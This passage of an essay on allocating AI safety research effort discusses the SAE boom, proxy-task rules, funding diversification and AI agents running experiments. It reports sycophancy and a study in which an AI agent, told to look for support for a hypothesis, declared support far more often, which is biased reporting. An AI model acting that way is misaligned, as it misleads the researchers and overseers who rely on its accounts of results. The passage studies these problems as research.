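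The team limits exploration without a proxy task to two weeks. Researchers stop every few days to ask what they have found. At the end, they check whether any of it helps with a real task, ideally with someone from outside the project. Work with slower feedback, such as designing new network architectures, gets more time. If two weeks produce nothing useful, the team can spend the next two on a different approach to the same problem.

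Under these rules, a team that designed a new SAE in 2024 would have had to try it on a practical task within weeks, alongside a linear probe. But the rules apply after a team has chosen its direction, so they would not have stopped a hundred people from choosing SAEs. The rules also depend on good proxy tasks. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly plan to lie. Such a detector could do very well in tests and still miss real deception.

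Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey's successful team at Anthropic, which ran the Sonnet 4.5 steering experiments, mostly follows its curiosity and uses tasks to check its findings at the end. They think this approach suits a team with unusually good judgement working on little-explored subjects, but not most of their readers.

### Whether such rules discourage discoveries

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that these discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen how their theories would change the world, least of all before inventing them. Ngo wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence.

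Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more practical work, in which he included much ordinary academic science. Anyone who thinks such work can make AI much safer should therefore usually prefer it. Ngo answered that practical work might reduce the risk, but only with luck, and could easily do harm. Mechanistic interpretability and the theory of agents were almost the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Shah agreed that any line of work might backfire but thought practical work as a whole substantially reduced the expected risk.

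They disagree mainly about how much practical work helps. The history of science can't settle this, because Newton and Darwin are famous for curiosity that led to discoveries, and nobody has a list of the equally curious people who found nothing.

Nanda and colleagues concede part of Ngo's point. They want some of the field to keep doing open-ended research, though they disagree about how much. But they expect too many people to choose it anyway, because researchers enjoy it.

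Much of the SAE boom went into small reductions in reconstruction error. These didn't show whether networks really use the concepts that SAEs find, which a curious researcher would have asked, or what SAEs were good for, which a practical one would have asked. The field could therefore have put fewer people on SAE variants without first deciding whether Ngo or Shah was right.

### Approaches that fail for different reasons

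Five months before the SAE boom, Kidd's *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023) called for a portfolio of research programmes with "decorrelated failure modes", meaning they would fail for unrelated reasons. Dung and Mai later recommended much the same for alignment techniques. SAEs and transcoders both rely on the assumption that a model's concepts are directions in its activations, so working on both offers little protection if that assumption is wrong. AI control would protect the field better because it doesn't rely on that assumption.

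Kidd, who helps run the MATS training programme, thought the field was mainly short of people who could lead research. Courses could train many engineers and assistants, but the nonprofit Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. If newcomers go where someone can supervise them, a training programme can spread them across methods by its choice of mentors. Capping each method at a fifth of the mentors would have limited the SAE boom without requiring anyone to predict how SAEs would do. But the cap might also have turned away good mentors, and one of the best tests of SAEs came from a mentored project.

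Funders can do something similar by reserving money for unpopular work, as Wu and O'Connor recommend. Suppose, as before, that each researcher-year has a 10% chance of settling whether a method is good. Moving 20 of 100 researcher-years from a popular method to a neglected one then lowers the chance of settling the question for the popular method by only about 0.02 percentage points, and creates an 88% chance of settling it for the neglected one. Most unpopular ideas are probably unpopular for good reasons, so a funder would still need a quality threshold, perhaps followed by a lottery among the proposals that meet it.

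Nobody could have imposed any of this on the whole field. AISI's funding programme began only in July 2025, after the main comparisons, and private funders had little influence over what companies' own researchers did. Company leaders can move whole teams, as DeepMind and later Anthropic did, but only within their own companies. The easiest rule to enforce would have been a grant condition requiring every SAE project a funder supported to include a comparison with a linear probe, paid for by the funder. This would not have required agreement across the field or a view about which method would win.

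### When AI systems run the experiments

In 2023 and 2024, people had to run most of these tests themselves. AI systems can now do much of the work. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose experiments on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test described each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried it out. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The main measure was

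compute multiplier = computing the best human expert needed to reach a given score ÷ computing the model needed to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, including the expert's pay.

For the price of one expert's run, a funder could therefore buy 32 AI runs, enough to give eight methods four trials each. This makes it less necessary to guess which method is best before trying them all. The early rounds of successive halving become cheap, as do repeat tests of abandoned methods. The finding that better labels improve steering with SAEs took 16 months to appear, but a routine retest might have produced it much sooner.

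These savings apply mainly where a good test already exists. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. Models were also worse than experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Without such repeats, a model using successive halving could drop the wrong half of the methods by chance.

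TasteVal also doesn't measure the choice of problem. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI classifier to check 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with an important component that was new to the literature. But it found none among the experts' submissions either, so the lack of novelty may be due to the kind of problem as much as to the models.

Cheap experiments won't produce much variety if every AI system prefers the same ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents soon converged on a few approaches when they chose their own directions, but when each began with a different direction, they kept exploring, improved faster and reached a better final result. One successful method, which used contrast-consistent search as a component, closed 93% of the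 gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Most of the field had abandoned contrast-consistent search, but it was still useful as part of another method. The agents' results may not carry over to larger systems, since another of their best ideas gave no clear improvement in Anthropic's production training.

A later experiment found similar convergence but no sign that it did harm. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Claude agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of models. For sycophancy, in which a model abandons the truth to agree with the user, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a well-known earlier paper. Teams that explored more widely did not get better results.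 Giving the agents human researchers' ideas as starting points didn't help either, even when each agent in a team got a different idea.

The literature may already have contained good methods for these problems, in which case more variety would have helped less. Chen and colleagues also judged the methods by benchmarks and automated audits. If all the methods shared a flaw that these tests could not detect, the results would not show how much harm the lack of variety had done.

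Other studies differ on how alike AI systems' choices are. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 AI-generated research ideas with human papers from the same areas. On average, the ideas were 7.5% closer to one another in meaning than the papers were, and they stayed nearer to the work they started from. Ideas from different models were more varied than the AI average, but this closed only about a third of the gap with human papers. Most of the models were fairly small, but the gap was even wider for GPT-5.4, the one large model.

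Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found no such narrowing. They ran two coding agents 20 times each on whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. One agent's methods were as varied as the human teams', and the other tried nearly three times as many statistical models. But these agents were given the question and chose only how to analyse it. Allocating research means choosing the question, which is closer to what Tang and Yang tested.

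In the same experiment, when the researchers told one AI agent to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its runs that declared support rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates barely changed. An AI system that decides whether a method has passed a test could be swayed in the same way, so whoever runs a staged plan should set the pass mark before seeing any results.

Relying on one AI system's judgement can be harmful even if its judgement is good. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that when all decision-makers use the same evaluation, the overall quality of their choices can fall even though each choice is more accurate by itself, because they all overlook the same good options. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, agree that several evaluators give better information than one if they are about equally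 good. Adding a much weaker model for the sake of variety might therefore make decisions worse.

If AI systems decided the whole allocation, their decisions would also be hard to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) list dividing resources between research directions as a task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People therefore can't reliably tell when an AI system has done it badly, and training the system on their approval would teach it their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors to be more correlated in research by AI systems than in human research, because the systems share weights and training data.

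A funder could use AI systems to run the experiments without letting them choose all the research directions. Each group of agents could start from a different method, including some that the field has abandoned, and the funder could give more computing time to the methods that reach a fixed score on a common test. Assigning directions takes very little effort. Wen and colleagues did it by giving each agent a different starting point.
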